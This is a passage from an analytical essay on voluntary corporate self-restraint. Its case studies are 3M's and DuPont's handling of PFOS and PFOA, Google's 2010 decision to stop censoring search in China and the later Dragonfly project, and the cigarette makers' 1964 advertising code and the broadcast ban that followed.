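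Some accounts, by contrast, overstate the role of lawsuits in 3M's exit. The PFAS Project, a university research group that tracks contamination, writes that lawsuits near 3M's factories helped push the company out of PFOS. But the suits that Minnesota Public Radio describes began in 2002, so in 2000 3M was probably worried about lawsuits that nobody had yet filed.

3M's exit was voluntary in the sense that no law forced it to stop, but the company was under pressure. The EPA was pressing it, its own test results were getting worse, and each further year of sales added to its potential liability. Concern about harm probably also played a part. Purdy, who had resigned three months before the announcement and had little reason to flatter the company, compared 3M to a driver who runs a stop sign, realises what has happened and stops, and DuPont to a hit-and-run driver.

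### DuPont builds its own supply

3M was the main manufacturer of PFOA until 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger*, and DuPont had long relied on it. DuPont had its own worries about the chemical. In 1981 it reassigned 50 women at its plant in Parkersburg, West Virginia, whose blood contained PFOA. In a 1993 memo, the company welcomed a possible substitute that accumulated far less in the livers of male mice. In a 1996 memo, the worst case was that regulators would classify PFOA as a carcinogen.

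DuPont could have changed its process when 3M left, but instead it began making PFOA at its Fayetteville Works in North Carolina in 2002. Three months later, it told state officials that tests suggested PFOA had seeped into the groundwater under the plant. The public did not find out until 2005. By 2006, Fayetteville was the only place in the United States still producing the chemical.

DuPont had more at stake than 3M because it needed PFOA, or something that worked as well, to make Teflon, while PFOA was only a minor product for 3M. Cortese (2004), in *DuPont, Now in the Frying Pan*, described Teflon on frying pans, carpets, clothing, electrical wires and the fabric roofs of football stadiums. DuPont also disputed the evidence, as it had with CFCs despite its 1975 pledge. It said nobody had reported health effects at the levels measured in workers or the public.

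In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of withholding information about PFOA's risks, including evidence from 1981 of birth defects in workers' babies. DuPont faced possible fines of more than $300 million and settled in 2005 for $16.5 million. The EPA's case was about this failure to report, although the PFAS Project describes the penalty as one for contaminating groundwater.

A month after the settlement, the EPA started a stewardship programme for PFOA and similar long-chain chemicals. Eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, agreed to cut emissions of the chemicals and the amounts in their products by 95% by 2010, and to eliminate the chemicals by 2015. The programme had no legal force, yet ITRC reports that all eight met both targets.

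This voluntary code left few rivals outside because the eight companies made or processed most of the supply. The regulator had just penalised the most prominent holdout, and companies had alternatives. In 2009 DuPont began replacing PFOA with a related chemical called GenX, which it described as less persistent. GenX later contaminated the Cape Fear River, which runs past the Fayetteville plant.

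### Where PFOS went, and what happened in people's blood

3M had made about 80% to 90% of the world's PFOS-related chemicals and was the only American producer of PFOS, so its departure left no domestic rival ready to take over. From 2002 the EPA also required companies to notify it before making or importing the discontinued chemicals, which gave the agency a chance to object. In the 2012 reporting round, no company reported making or importing PFOS in the United States above the 25,000-pound threshold.

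Production moved abroad. Chinese output of PFOS grew as American output ended, and by early 2017 China was the only country known to be producing it. PFOA production also grew in China, India and Russia, which may have offset the reductions under the American programme. Nobody has published full production figures, so nobody can calculate how much production moved abroad because of 3M's decision.

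Blood tests give a better idea of what the exit achieved in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention measures both chemicals in a national sample of people aged 12 and over. The table gives the averages in micrograms per litre.

| Survey years | PFOS | PFOA |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 30.4 | 5.2 |
| 2003–2004 | 20.7 | 4.0 |
| 2007–2008 | 13.2 | 4.1 |
| 2017–2018 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

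The average PFOS level in Americans' blood fell by 86% over about eighteen years. With a half-life of four years, it would have fallen to about 1.3 if all exposure had stopped, so some exposure must have continued, probably from old carpets, food and contaminated water. But the fall is much too large to be consistent with the claim that someone else would have supplied Americans with the same chemical.

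The PFOA figures follow a different pattern, which matches DuPont's conduct. The average dropped after 3M's announcement, stayed level between 2003 and 2008 while DuPont was producing at Fayetteville, and then fell by about two-thirds as the stewardship programme took effect. National averages cannot prove the cause, and they don't cover people who live near Chinese factories. But they suggest that 3M's exit removed much more of the PFOS problem than of the PFOA problem, because a rival was ready to replace 3M only in PFOA.

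### The law catches up

Canada prohibited most uses of PFOS in 2008. In 2009 the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a United Nations treaty on long-lived pollutants, restricted PFOS but allowed a list of uses to continue. In 2019 they listed PFOA for elimination, a stricter category, though with exemptions. China has ratified the treaty, but the United States has not. Before the first of these limits, 3M had stayed out of PFOS for years while foreign competitors were free to make it, so its exit counts as "held alone".

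The EPA did not limit PFOS and PFOA in drinking water until 2024, when it set a maximum of 4 parts per trillion for each, with compliance due in 2029. Water suppliers and industry groups challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 18 September 2026. A lawyer's account in the National Law Review, *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits*, predicted that the PFOS and PFOA limits would survive.

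The Trump administration is defending those two limits but wants to give suppliers more time to meet them. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), still a proposal in October 2026, would let suppliers apply for an extension to 2031. Those with more than 12 parts per trillion would have to lower their levels to qualify, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water*. A second proposal would withdraw the limits on four other PFAS, including GenX. In January 2026 the court had refused to strike those four limits without a full hearing, according to *PFAS in Drinking Water* from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

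The companies themselves are more exposed to Superfund, the American law that makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. In 2003 Higgins thought it unlikely that PFOS would count as a hazardous substance under that law. The EPA classified both PFOS and PFOA as hazardous substances in 2024, and the appeals court upheld the decision in August 2026. Industry groups did not appeal to the Supreme Court before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EPA's PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay*. The government and private parties can therefore recover cleanup costs from companies for pollution that dates back decades.

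### 3M leaves the rest

In December 2022, 3M said it would stop making all PFAS and "work to discontinue" using them in its products by the end of 2025. The chemicals brought in $1.3 billion a year, about four times the sales affected in 2000. By then the company faced many lawsuits, and Johnson (2022), in *Despite 3M's phase-out, problem of cleaning up PFAS remains*, quotes an environmental campaigner who credited the decision to liability and government pressure. The 2022 decision is therefore weaker evidence of self-restraint than the exit in 2000. Chemours, the DuPont spin-off that took over the Teflon business, said at the time that it remained committed to fluorine chemistry.

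3M kept the first and easier half of its 2022 commitment, which was to stop making PFAS by the end of 2025. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026) and 3M's *Information and related resources* both report that it did so on time. The second half, removing PFAS from its products, is unfinished, so the commitment is "still running". 3M still buys components that contain PFAS, such as batteries, circuit boards and seals. ChemSec's *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026), a campaign group's check of the company's own product data, counted almost 7,000 products that no longer contain PFAS, mostly abrasives and tapes, and about 14,000 that still do. ChemSec also found that 3M's sales of the PFAS it made more than doubled in 2025, the last year of production.

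3M still had to pay for the chemicals it had made before it stopped. It settled with the state of Minnesota for $850 million in 2018, and in 2023 it agreed to pay American public water suppliers about $10.3 billion over thirteen years. The second sum is about 32 times the annual sales that 3M gave up in 2000. Much of that liability comes from chemicals 3M sold after the monkey studies of the late 1970s.

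## Google stops censoring search in mainland China

In March 2010 Google stopped removing politically sensitive results from its search engine for mainland China, which Chinese law required every search company there to do. Like 3M, it acted without waiting for a law that would bind its rivals. Google gave up a practice rather than a product, and it had defended that practice before Congress four years earlier.

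### Why Google agreed to censor in 2006

From 2000 Google ran an unfiltered Chinese-language version of google.com on servers outside China. In the autumn of 2002 users in China lost access to it for about two weeks, and afterwards it was slow and unreliable. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Schrage (2006), a Google vice president, told Congress that Chinese users could not reach the site about 10% of the time and that its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. He blamed the companies that carried internet traffic into China, which had to filter it at the border. Google could avoid this filtering only by running servers inside the country, which required a government licence that obliged it to censor. Baidu's market share had risen from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's had dropped below 30%.

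Google opened a censored site, google.cn, in January 2006. *Google.cn Filtering* (Nart, 2006) reports tests of the site for the OpenNet Initiative, a project that tracked internet censorship. In those tests, google.cn left out the BBC's news site, two human rights groups and every page on the free hosting service Geocities.

Google argued that people in China would still get more information than before. It estimated that filtering would remove results from fewer than 2% of searches, since most people were looking for things like local news, weather and games. In *Google in China*, McLaughlin (2006), Google's senior policy counsel, accepted that filtering compromised the company's mission but thought that offering no search to a fifth of humanity did so "far more severely". Schrage added a version of the leakage argument, saying that without Google, Chinese users would depend on search companies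 that cared less about access to information.

The 2% figure understates the filtering's effect, because the filtering fell mostly on politics, where people in China had the fewest other sources. But the border filters were already stopping many political searches from reaching Google, so the censored site took away little that users could get before. The main change was that Google now did some of the government's filtering itself, which Schrage conceded was the strongest argument for staying out.

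Google also set itself some limits. It told users when it had removed results, although Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* notes that the company gave no further details. It kept its email and blogging services off Chinese servers so that the authorities could not demand users' records there, and it kept the unfiltered google.com available. Schrage acknowledged that the motive was partly commercial, saying it would be "disingenuous" to claim that Google didn't care about such a large market.

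He also pledged that if Google found it could not achieve its aims in China, it would "not hesitate to reconsider". Like DuPont in its promise about CFCs, Google named no test for deciding this and no outside judge.

### From the cyberattack to the licence renewal

On 12 January 2010 Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) announced that attackers in China had broken into the company's systems in December and stolen intellectual property. Google believed one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. At least twenty other large companies had been targets too. Google had also found that outsiders were routinely reading the accounts of dozens of people who campaigned for human rights in China, probably after tricking them into giving up their passwords.

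In the announcement, Google linked these discoveries to the Chinese government's blocking of more foreign websites over the previous year, and quoted its 2006 promise to reconsider. It said it would no longer censor google.cn. It would ask the government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine, and accepted that it might have to close the site and its Chinese offices.

The government replied that self-censorship was not negotiable. On 22 March Google began redirecting visitors from google.cn to its Hong Kong site, where mainland censorship rules did not apply. In its statement that day, Google (2010) called the arrangement "entirely legal" and said it would keep its research and sales staff in China. A Chinese official said Google had broken a written promise it made when it entered the market, according to AFP's *Google stops China censorship, Beijing condemns move* (2010).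 For people on the mainland, the change largely restored the situation before 2006, when Google did not remove results but searches had to pass through the government's filters at the border.

Google's licence to run a commercial website in China was due to expire on 30 June, and officials said they would not renew it while the automatic redirect continued. In the last days of June, Google replaced the redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site. In *Google vs. China comes to a head*, Weintraub (2010) tried to type in the search box and found that the whole page was one link. In a post quoted on a Harvard-hosted blog, *Would Google.CN be a “Non-Search Engine” Site* (2010), Google said that services such as music and translation could stay on google.cn because they needed no filtering. The digital rights group EFF wrote that Google had "carefully walked back" part of its policy.

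The government renewed the licence in July. *China confirms it renewed Google operating license* (Tran, 2010) reports an official's statement that Google's Chinese operating company had promised to provide no "lawbreaking content". Google.cn no longer had a search engine to censor, so Google's search results stayed unfiltered, though the concession meant users had to click once more to reach them. The government renewed the licence again in 2011, according to Index on Censorship's *Google's ICP licence renewed in China* (2011).

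### What it cost

Google had 35.6% of the Chinese search market at the end of 2009, according to figures from the research firm Analysys International in CIO's *Google search share falls again in China* (2010). The table gives the firm's later figures through 2010, from AFP's *Google loses out in Chinese search engine market* (2010) and *Baidu edges ahead in Chinese online market* (2011).

| Quarter of 2010 | Google | Baidu |
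|---|---|---|
| First | 30.9% | 64% |
| Second | 24.2% | 70% |
| Third | 21.6% | 73% |
| Fourth | 19.6% | 75.5% |

Over these quarters Baidu gained almost exactly what Google lost. The last row is uncertain because The Next Web's *Google regains search share in China* (2011) reported that Google's share of search advertising revenue recovered to 23.1% that quarter.

Google's revenue in China probably did not fall with its market share. The search market nearly doubled in a year, to 3.85 billion yuan ($585 million) in the fourth quarter of 2010. If Analysys's figures are shares of revenue, Google earned about 750 million yuan that quarter, up from roughly 700 million a year earlier. *Google profile in China shrinking* (McDonald, 2011) describes the figures as shares of search traffic, but it also quotes a Google spokeswoman who said that revenue in China had grown.

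Google lost growth in China. If it had kept its 35.6% market share, it would have taken in about $94 million more in the fourth quarter of 2010, or about $375 million over a full year at that rate. That is about 1.3% of its 2010 worldwide revenue of $29.3 billion. Analysys put its actual revenue in China that year at $409 million, less than 1.5% of the total. Relative to the company's size, the sacrifice was about as small as DuPont's in giving up CFCs or 3M's in giving up stain repellents.

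Google's future prospects in China mattered more than its current figures there. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, thought Chinese could become the internet's main language within five years, according to Newsday's *Google's decision on China traces back to founders*. Investors seem to have expected Baidu to benefit, since its American shares rose about 50% between Google's first announcement and the redirect, according to press reports collected by China Digital Times.

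Google kept selling advertisements for Chinese websites and for companies that wanted customers abroad, since this business did not depend on having a search engine in China. McDonald explains that Beijing had a reason to leave it alone because Chinese websites and advertisers benefited from it. Google lost other business. China Unicom, the second-largest mobile operator, said it would not install Google search on new phones, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brin drove Google to pull back in China*. The web portal Sina dropped Google as its search provider a year later. That same week, a government newspaper reported that three Google units were under investigation for possible tax offences, which Google denied.

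### Principle, the attack or a losing position

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, pushed hardest for the decision. He had left the Soviet Union with his family when he was six, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that China's censorship reminded him of the "totalitarianism" of his youth, according to Benton Institute's *Brin Drove Google's Pullback*. In each of the two previous years, he had abstained when shareholders voted on proposals that Google defy Chinese censorship. Schmidt wanted to stay in China, but Fortune's *What Google in China shows* (2010) reports that Brin overruled him and other top executives. Weintraub's *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end* (2011) cites the journalist Ken Auletta's account that Page sided with Brin.

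The founders could insist because Google had two classes of shares. Page and Brin held 58% of the votes and Schmidt less than 10%, according to *Google Founders Likely Force Behind China Stand*, a news report from that week. No bidder could reverse the decision by buying Google without their consent. Their control explains how they could act but not why, since they had also been in charge when Google agreed to censor in 2006.

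Brin called the attack the "straw that broke the camel's back". The attack cannot be the whole explanation, because ending censorship did not make Gmail safer, and none of the other targets is known to have given up business in China in response. But it did weaken the case Google had made in 2006, because Google had kept Gmail off Chinese servers to protect its users, and the attackers went after activists' accounts anyway.

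Fannin (2010), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls the exit "first a business decision" by a company that had already lost to Baidu. She says Baidu understood local users better and had a wide lead. Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google's Chinese operation, resigned in September 2009. That December, before Google announced anything, Fannin wrote that a retreat would not shock her.

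Her own figures weaken her argument, though. Google's share of Chinese search revenue had risen from 15% in mid-2006 to more than a third by the end of 2009, so it was giving up a business that had been gaining ground. The executive with the most reason to care about profit wanted to stay. If Google had only wanted to cut its losses, it could have left quietly instead of publicly confronting the government that licensed its remaining services. Its second place in the market probably made the decision easier, but doesn't explain why it acted so publicly. Brin's objection, which became urgent after the attack, explains that better.

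### Rivals and the law that never passed

None of Google's large rivals stopped censoring. Baidu had always filtered its results. In 2006, Human Rights Watch found that a test version of Microsoft's Chinese search engine removed web pages and blocked some keywords. As Google prepared to leave, Powell (2010) reported in *Who wins when Google leaves China* that Microsoft wanted its share of the market. Microsoft's Bing stayed in China and continued to censor. Yahoo had handed its Chinese business to the local company Alibaba in 2005.

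Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had signed the same voluntary code on online free speech and privacy in October 2008, when they joined human rights groups in the Global Network Initiative. Google and Microsoft made opposite choices about censorship in China while both were members, so the code evidently left the decision to each company.

Representative Christopher Smith proposed binding rules in the Global Online Freedom Act in February 2006, the day after Schrage testified. Versions of the bill would have limited the personal data that American internet companies could store in countries that censor, and required the companies to disclose what they filtered. Smith reintroduced it in later years, but Congress never passed it. Schrage had asked for milder measures. He wanted the industry to write common principles and the government to treat censorship as a trade barrier.

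The bill might have constrained Microsoft, but it would have had much less effect on Baidu, which had three-quarters of the market by the end of 2010. A treaty eventually bound DuPont's foreign rivals, but only the Chinese government could have barred Baidu from censoring search results, and that government required the censorship.

### Dragonfly

In August 2018 the news site The Intercept reported that Google was secretly building a search app for China, called Dragonfly, that would block websites and search terms the government banned. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, acknowledged the project at a staff meeting and called it "exploratory", according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Google in China*. Brin told the same meeting that a new China project came along "every year or so". Someone in the room began leaking their remarks while they were still talking.

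Brin, who had forced the 2010 decision, was now playing down a plan to undo it. He and Page still held most of the shareholder votes, so their control protected the restraint only as long as they wanted it to. The argument for offering censored search in China had changed little. That October, Pichai told a conference that Google could answer well over 99% of queries there, much as Schrage had said that filtering would affect fewer than 2%.

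Employees objected more forcefully than they had in 2006. More than a thousand signed a letter demanding a say in the ethics of the company's projects. Two months before, a staff protest had led Google to promise not to build AI for weapons. Some employees resigned. In *Old China Hand* (2018), a former employee who had been at Google during its first attempt in China wrote that it had "ended in disaster". American politicians of both parties also criticised the plan. In December Pichai told a House committee that Google had no plans to launch search in China, and in July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate committee that the company had ended Dragonfly.

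The protest probably mattered a great deal, since Dragonfly had gone ahead quietly until the press exposed it. But Google would also have needed the Chinese government's approval, which it never announced receiving, so the project might have failed without any protest.

Google has not run a search engine in mainland China since March 2010, and as of October 2026 it had announced no plan to return. Since 2014 the government has blocked the Hong Kong site and most of Google's other services on the mainland, so Google could not simply go back to serving mainland users from Hong Kong. It would almost certainly have to censor results again to return. Its refusal to censor therefore counts as "held alone", although its own managers came close to abandoning that refusal.

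## The cigarette makers' advertising code and the broadcast ban

Unlike Google, which stopped censoring search while its rivals carried on, the American cigarette makers acted together. In 1964 nine of them signed a code that limited their advertising, while a federal agency was preparing stricter rules. Five years later they offered to take their commercials off radio and television, and Congress wrote the withdrawal into law.

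### The pressure of 1964

On 11 January 1964, a committee appointed by the Surgeon General reported that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and is associated with a 70% increase in men's death rates. The companies could not easily call the committee biased, because the tobacco industry's representatives, like those of the health groups, had been able to veto any candidate for it without giving a reason (Klebe 1979, *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*).

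Smokers reacted quickly, but their fright did not last. Pontius (1966) reports in *Decision and Aftermath*, a master's thesis on the code, that February's shipments were 29.2 billion cigarettes, 23% fewer than a year earlier. By April, shipments were almost 5% above the previous year's, according to TIME's *Tobacco*.

The threat from the government lasted longer. A week after the report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed that every pack and advertisement carry a prominent health warning. It also wanted to ban words and pictures implying that smoking was good for people, and to allow filter claims only if they were based on a standard test. It suggested that the industry write a voluntary code for advertising that appealed to the young.

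The companies most feared the warning in advertisements. Bowman Gray, chairman of the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, said it "would subvert the purpose of advertising". At hearings in March the industry argued that the FTC had no power to make such rules and that regulation was a job for Congress, where members from tobacco-growing states could soften a bill. Its lawyers added that the companies had been working on a code for some time. One of the lawyers, Paul Porter, reportedly asked the Justice Department whether signing the code together would break the antitrust laws, which restrict agreements between competitors. The companies announced the code that spring, before they had an answer.

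The cigarette makers had tried something looser in 1963, when their trade association, the Tobacco Institute, advised members not to aim advertising at the young. The companies pulled their advertising from college newspapers and radio. Two months later a campaign appeared with the slogan "Lucky Strike separates the men from the boys -- but not from the girls." Other manufacturers complained that one company's impropriety was hurting them all. Lucky Strike's advertising director replied that the campaign was obviously for adults. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute or punish anyone.

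### What the code required

The cigarette makers' 1964 code barred companies from advertising in school or college publications, in comics, or on programmes "directed primarily" to people under 21. Models had to be, and look, at least 25. Athletes could not appear as smokers, and celebrities with a special appeal to the young could not endorse a brand. Advertisements could not present smoking as "essential" to social prominence, success or sexual attraction.

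The code allowed a health claim only if it was medically significant and backed by valid scientific data, or if the advertisement carried a disclaimer. It set similar limits on claims about filters and about removing particular ingredients from the smoke.

Some of the code's restrictions were loosely worded. Advertisers could still show successful, attractive smokers if nothing suggested that cigarettes had made them so. The restriction on programmes directed primarily at people under 21 did not cover television programmes that whole families watched. The code also did not require a health warning. Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon, the industry's most persistent critic in Congress, told a House committee that this showed the limits of the industry's ability to regulate itself.

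The enforcement provisions were stricter than those of most voluntary codes. An administrator with "complete and final authority" had to approve each advertisement before it ran. He could publicise violations and impose a fine of up to $100,000 for each. Neither he nor his staff could hold any financial interest in a tobacco company. DuPont had decided for itself whether the conditions of its CFC pledge had been met, but the cigarette makers gave the decisions under their code to an outsider of their choosing. In June they appointed Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey.

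By Pontius's figures, a single brand's yearly advertising budget ranged from $1 million to $10 million, so the maximum fine was only 1% to 10% of it.

### What changed in the advertisements

Meyner began by consulting the FTC and the Surgeon General. He wondered aloud whether advertisements might simply show the pack, and said he would judge the total impression of an advertisement instead of its individual words. That autumn he gave the companies guidelines. The companies could not use trade words such as "Micronite" or "Deep-Weave" to describe a filter, or claim that a filter did anything, and they had to emphasise flavour more than filtration. He also ruled out what he called euphoria, meaning any suggestion that smoking contributed to a person's well-being, romance or business success.

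Companies had to mail Meyner their ideas before production and the finished advertisements afterwards, and allow at least a week for each review. By December his office was reviewing 30 or 40 items a day. Meyner said he had required changes to most of the advertisements he received, which covered more than 150 brands. The code took effect on 1 January 1965.

Pontius assessed the code's effect by comparing magazine advertisements from late 1964 with those from early 1965, and by taping television commercials. Pall Mall, Chesterfield and Lucky Strike advertisements had hardly changed. One Camel commercial had shown men in a weather plane flying through a hurricane, then lighting cigarettes in clear air. The approved version kept the pictures but used a calmer script that presented the hurricane as routine work. Re-recording the voice cost about $400. Newport's claim changed from smoking fresher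 to tasting fresher. The code's supporters could point to older models, fewer boasts about filters and the end of endorsements by sports stars, but few magazine readers would have noticed a difference.

This comparison probably understates the code's effect, because companies had started adjusting months earlier. Between January and October 1964, Pontius's own examples show, Kent replaced a young couple who seemed to be on a date with an older married couple, and Chesterfield replaced its rock climbers with portraits of a potter and a farmer. Pontius may also have expected too much of a code whose signatories all wanted to go on selling cigarettes. But his main criticism, that Meyner had promised to judge whole advertisements and mostly corrected words, stands up well.

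The code could leave smokers worse informed, as it did with the Carlton brand. Carlton's advertisements had printed the tar and nicotine content of each cigarette. American Tobacco removed the numbers to comply with Meyner's reading of the code, and the new advertisements described Carlton as light and mild.

Meyner hardly enforced the youth rule on television. In December 1964 he said he would "move in" if he saw cigarette companies advertising on shows aimed at the young. A month later he said he was relying on the companies' judgement and not checking audiences. In early 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, counted 13.3 billion viewings of cigarette commercials in a single month of 1968 (FCC 1969). Children aged 2 to 11 accounted for more than 13% of these viewings and teenagers for another 10%, about 3 billion in total, and both groups were seeing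 more commercials than a year before. The companies may still have kept to the code, since most of these children may have been watching programmes for adults.

Pontius, whose account ends in the spring of 1966, records no fine. The absence of fines is little evidence of how well companies behaved, because an advertiser who had Meyner's approval in advance could hardly be in violation, and the weakness was in what he approved.

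### Holding off the FTC

The companies also meant the code to forestall regulation, and Pontius concludes that influencing the government was the main reason they wrote it.

In June 1964 members of a House committee pressed Paul Rand Dixon, the FTC's chairman, to drop a rule requiring warnings on cigarette packs from January 1965 and in advertisements from July. Dixon told them that the commission had already voted for the rule, and he handed out printed copies. The committee's chairman then asked him to wait until Congress had considered the question, and Dixon agreed.

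When Congress took up cigarette warnings in 1965, the industry's allies asked for time to see whether the code would work. Gray urged Congress to nullify the FTC's rule and, if it had to do more, to require only a "fair and factual" statement on packs. Broadcasters and advertising associations also opposed warnings in advertisements, and the industry brought many scientific witnesses to dispute the evidence against smoking. The Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which President Johnson signed on 27 July, required packs to say "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It also barred the FTC from requiring any warning in advertisements until July 1969.

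The tobacco states might have won this delay without the code, since they had powerful members in both houses. But the code gave other legislators a respectable reason to vote with them. Before the vote, Dixon had written to the Senate that the code had produced "no material improvements". Pontius thought the victory was hollow, because Congress had now officially declared smoking a possible hazard and would find the next step easier.

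The companies evidently thought the method worth repeating. Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996), in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, found the industry still making use of the code's existence 32 years after signing it. Documents from abroad show its motives more clearly. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* describes a plan from around 2000 to list the marketing practices the companies might give up, preferably voluntarily, and so "put the matter to bed" for years. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* describes how the companies promoted a voluntary code before the health ministry introduced a bill in 1994, and rejected a rival version that would have banned celebrity testimonials. This evidence dates from decades later, so it cannot prove what the nine companies intended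 in 1964, but it does show that the industry came to see voluntary codes as a way to hold off legislation.

### Lorillard leaves

On 25 March 1966 the FTC told the cigarette companies that factual tar and nicotine figures would be acceptable in advertisements, reversing a policy of keeping them out that it had maintained since 1960 through an agreement with the industry. Lorillard, which made Kent, resigned from the code within a week and was reportedly preparing advertisements with the figures. Meyner refused to accept the FTC's change. In May American Tobacco put the figures back on Carlton packs and ran them in newspapers.

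Calfee (1985), in the FTC economics bureau paper *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, explains why such agreements break. An advertisement that says "our brand has less tar" reminds every smoker that tar is dangerous. All the companies lose sales to that fear, but only the advertiser gains the customers who switch. If a campaign in a 100-unit market cuts every company's sales by 5% but wins the advertiser one unit from its rivals, an advertiser that was selling 10 units ends up with 10.5, while one that was selling 40 ends up with 39. The smaller firm therefore has more reason to leave the agreement, and once it does, its rivals have to defend themselves.

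Calfee goes further and argues that the agreements hurt smokers. From 1957 to 1960, when companies competed openly on tar and nicotine, the average content of both in the cigarettes people bought fell by more than a third. After the 1960 agreement it fell much more slowly. His figures come from smoking machines, and in 1985 the FTC was planning to change its tests in response to criticism, so the figures are an uncertain guide to what smokers breathed in. His point about incentives does not depend on them, because the code restrained competition in health information as well as in glamour. A company that wanted to publish accurate tar and nicotine figures had to leave the code or defy its administrator.

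By the standard used here, the code "collapsed". Cigarette makers had followed its ban on sports endorsements, but its screening let most campaigns through, and the first signatory to leave did so fifteen months after the code took effect.

### Free messages against smoking

On 2 June 1967, after a complaint by John Banzhaf, a lawyer who later ran the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, the FCC ruled that the fairness doctrine covered cigarette commercials. The doctrine required broadcasters who aired one side of a controversial issue to give time to the other, and the FCC reasoned that the commercials gave reasons to smoke. Any station that ran them had to devote a significant amount of time to the dangers of smoking, at no charge to the campaigners. In practice, stations broadcast about one message against smoking for every three cigarette commercials, according to the National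 Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*.

Cigarette sales per person started to fall in 1968. Sherman (2021), in *Cigarette Ads Are Banned from Broadcast Media*, reports that observers attributed this partly to fewer young people taking up smoking, as the anti-smoking messages had helped make them worry about it.

The provisions that had kept regulators away from cigarette advertising were due to expire on 1 July 1969. That February the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television unless Congress decided otherwise. It said voluntary action by broadcasters should be considered first, and asked why stations that already refused to advertise hard liquor would accept cigarettes. The cigarette companies spent more than three-quarters of their advertising money on broadcasting, $244.4 million in 1967, and cigarettes supplied about 8% of television's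 advertising revenue.

Some businesses had already given up cigarette money on their own. The *New Yorker* and the *Saturday Review* stopped taking cigarette advertisements in 1964, and the *Boston Globe* did so in 1969. David Ogilvy and William Bernbach, the founders of two large advertising agencies, said their firms would not accept a cigarette account. But the businesses with the most to lose stayed out. Pontius notes that in 1964 no television station joined in, nor did any agency that then had a cigarette account. Yet even television might have lost little. The president of CBS, one of the national networks, said that year that other advertisers would more than make up for any fall in cigarette business.

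### The companies offer to leave television

In June 1969 the companies seemed to be winning again. The House passed a bill that strengthened the warning on packs but barred federal agencies from regulating cigarette advertising for six more years and barred the states from doing so permanently. The bill provoked a backlash in the Senate. The *New York Times* announced that it would require a health warning in any cigarette advertisement it printed.

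Self-regulation had also lost credibility. Warren Braren had managed the New York office that applied the broadcasters' own advertising code, which was separate from Meyner's. He testified that networks and agencies regularly overruled his staff, and that the broadcasters' association had deliberately misled Congress about how well the code protected young people. On 8 July the association offered to phase out cigarette commercials over about three years, starting in January 1970.

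Two weeks later Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, spoke for the manufacturers before a Senate subcommittee and offered to go faster. The companies would stop all broadcast advertising on 31 December 1969 if the broadcasters cooperated, and by September 1970 in any case, when their contracts ran out. In return they asked for antitrust protection, because the broadcasters, who stood to lose some $225 million a year, might sue them for colluding.

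Cigarette companies had fought a printed warning for five years, but they gave up their best advertising medium. One reason may be that most of their television spending only offset their rivals' spending. Suppose two companies each earn 50 before advertising costs, and television advertising costs each of them 10. A company that advertises while its rival does not takes 15 of the rival's earnings. The table shows what one company earns in each case.

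| The company's choice | Earns if its rival advertises | Earns if its rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise on television | 40 | 55 |
| Stop | 35 | 50 |

Each company earns more by advertising, whatever its rival does, so both advertise and earn 40. If a law stops both from advertising, each earns 50. Unlike the two firms in the first section's example, the cigarette makers could want such a law even if they didn't care about the harm.

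The example assumes that commercials persuade smokers to switch brands but do not recruit new smokers, which Sherman describes as the common view in the industry. If television also recruited smokers, a ban would reduce the companies' sales, and they would benefit only if they saved more than they lost.

The fairness doctrine gave them a second reason. Each company's commercials obliged stations to broadcast anti-smoking messages, which frightened every company's customers. A company that quit television on its own would lose its commercials and still be hurt by the messages its rivals' commercials triggered. If all the companies quit, stations would no longer have to air the messages for free. A statutory ban would also protect existing brands, because newcomers would find it harder to take their customers without television. And it would remove the antitrust problem, since the companies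 could all quit without making an agreement with one another.

The prospect of losing television anyway must also have strongly influenced the companies. They made their offer five months after the FCC proposed its ban, and nothing suggests they would have made it without that proposal.

President Nixon signed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act on 1 April 1970, banning cigarette commercials from radio and television starting 2 January 1971. The negotiators had delayed the ban by a day so that stations could sell advertising time during the New Year's Day football games. They evidently expected cigarette companies to buy it, although Cullman had said the companies would be off the air by September.

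### After the ban

The companies moved their money to magazines and sponsorship. Within a month of the ban, consumer magazines carried more than twice as many pages of cigarette advertising as a year earlier. Philip Morris, Liggett & Myers and R. J. Reynolds sponsored motor races named after their brands, and some placed their signs where television cameras would catch them. Congress had to extend the ban to little cigars in 1973. If the 1967 broadcast figure was three-quarters of the total, the companies spent at most about $326 million on advertising that year. By 1991 they were spending $4.6 billion on advertising and promotion, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994). That is about fourteen times as much, though consumer prices had roughly quadrupled and the later figure includes promotions as well as advertisements.

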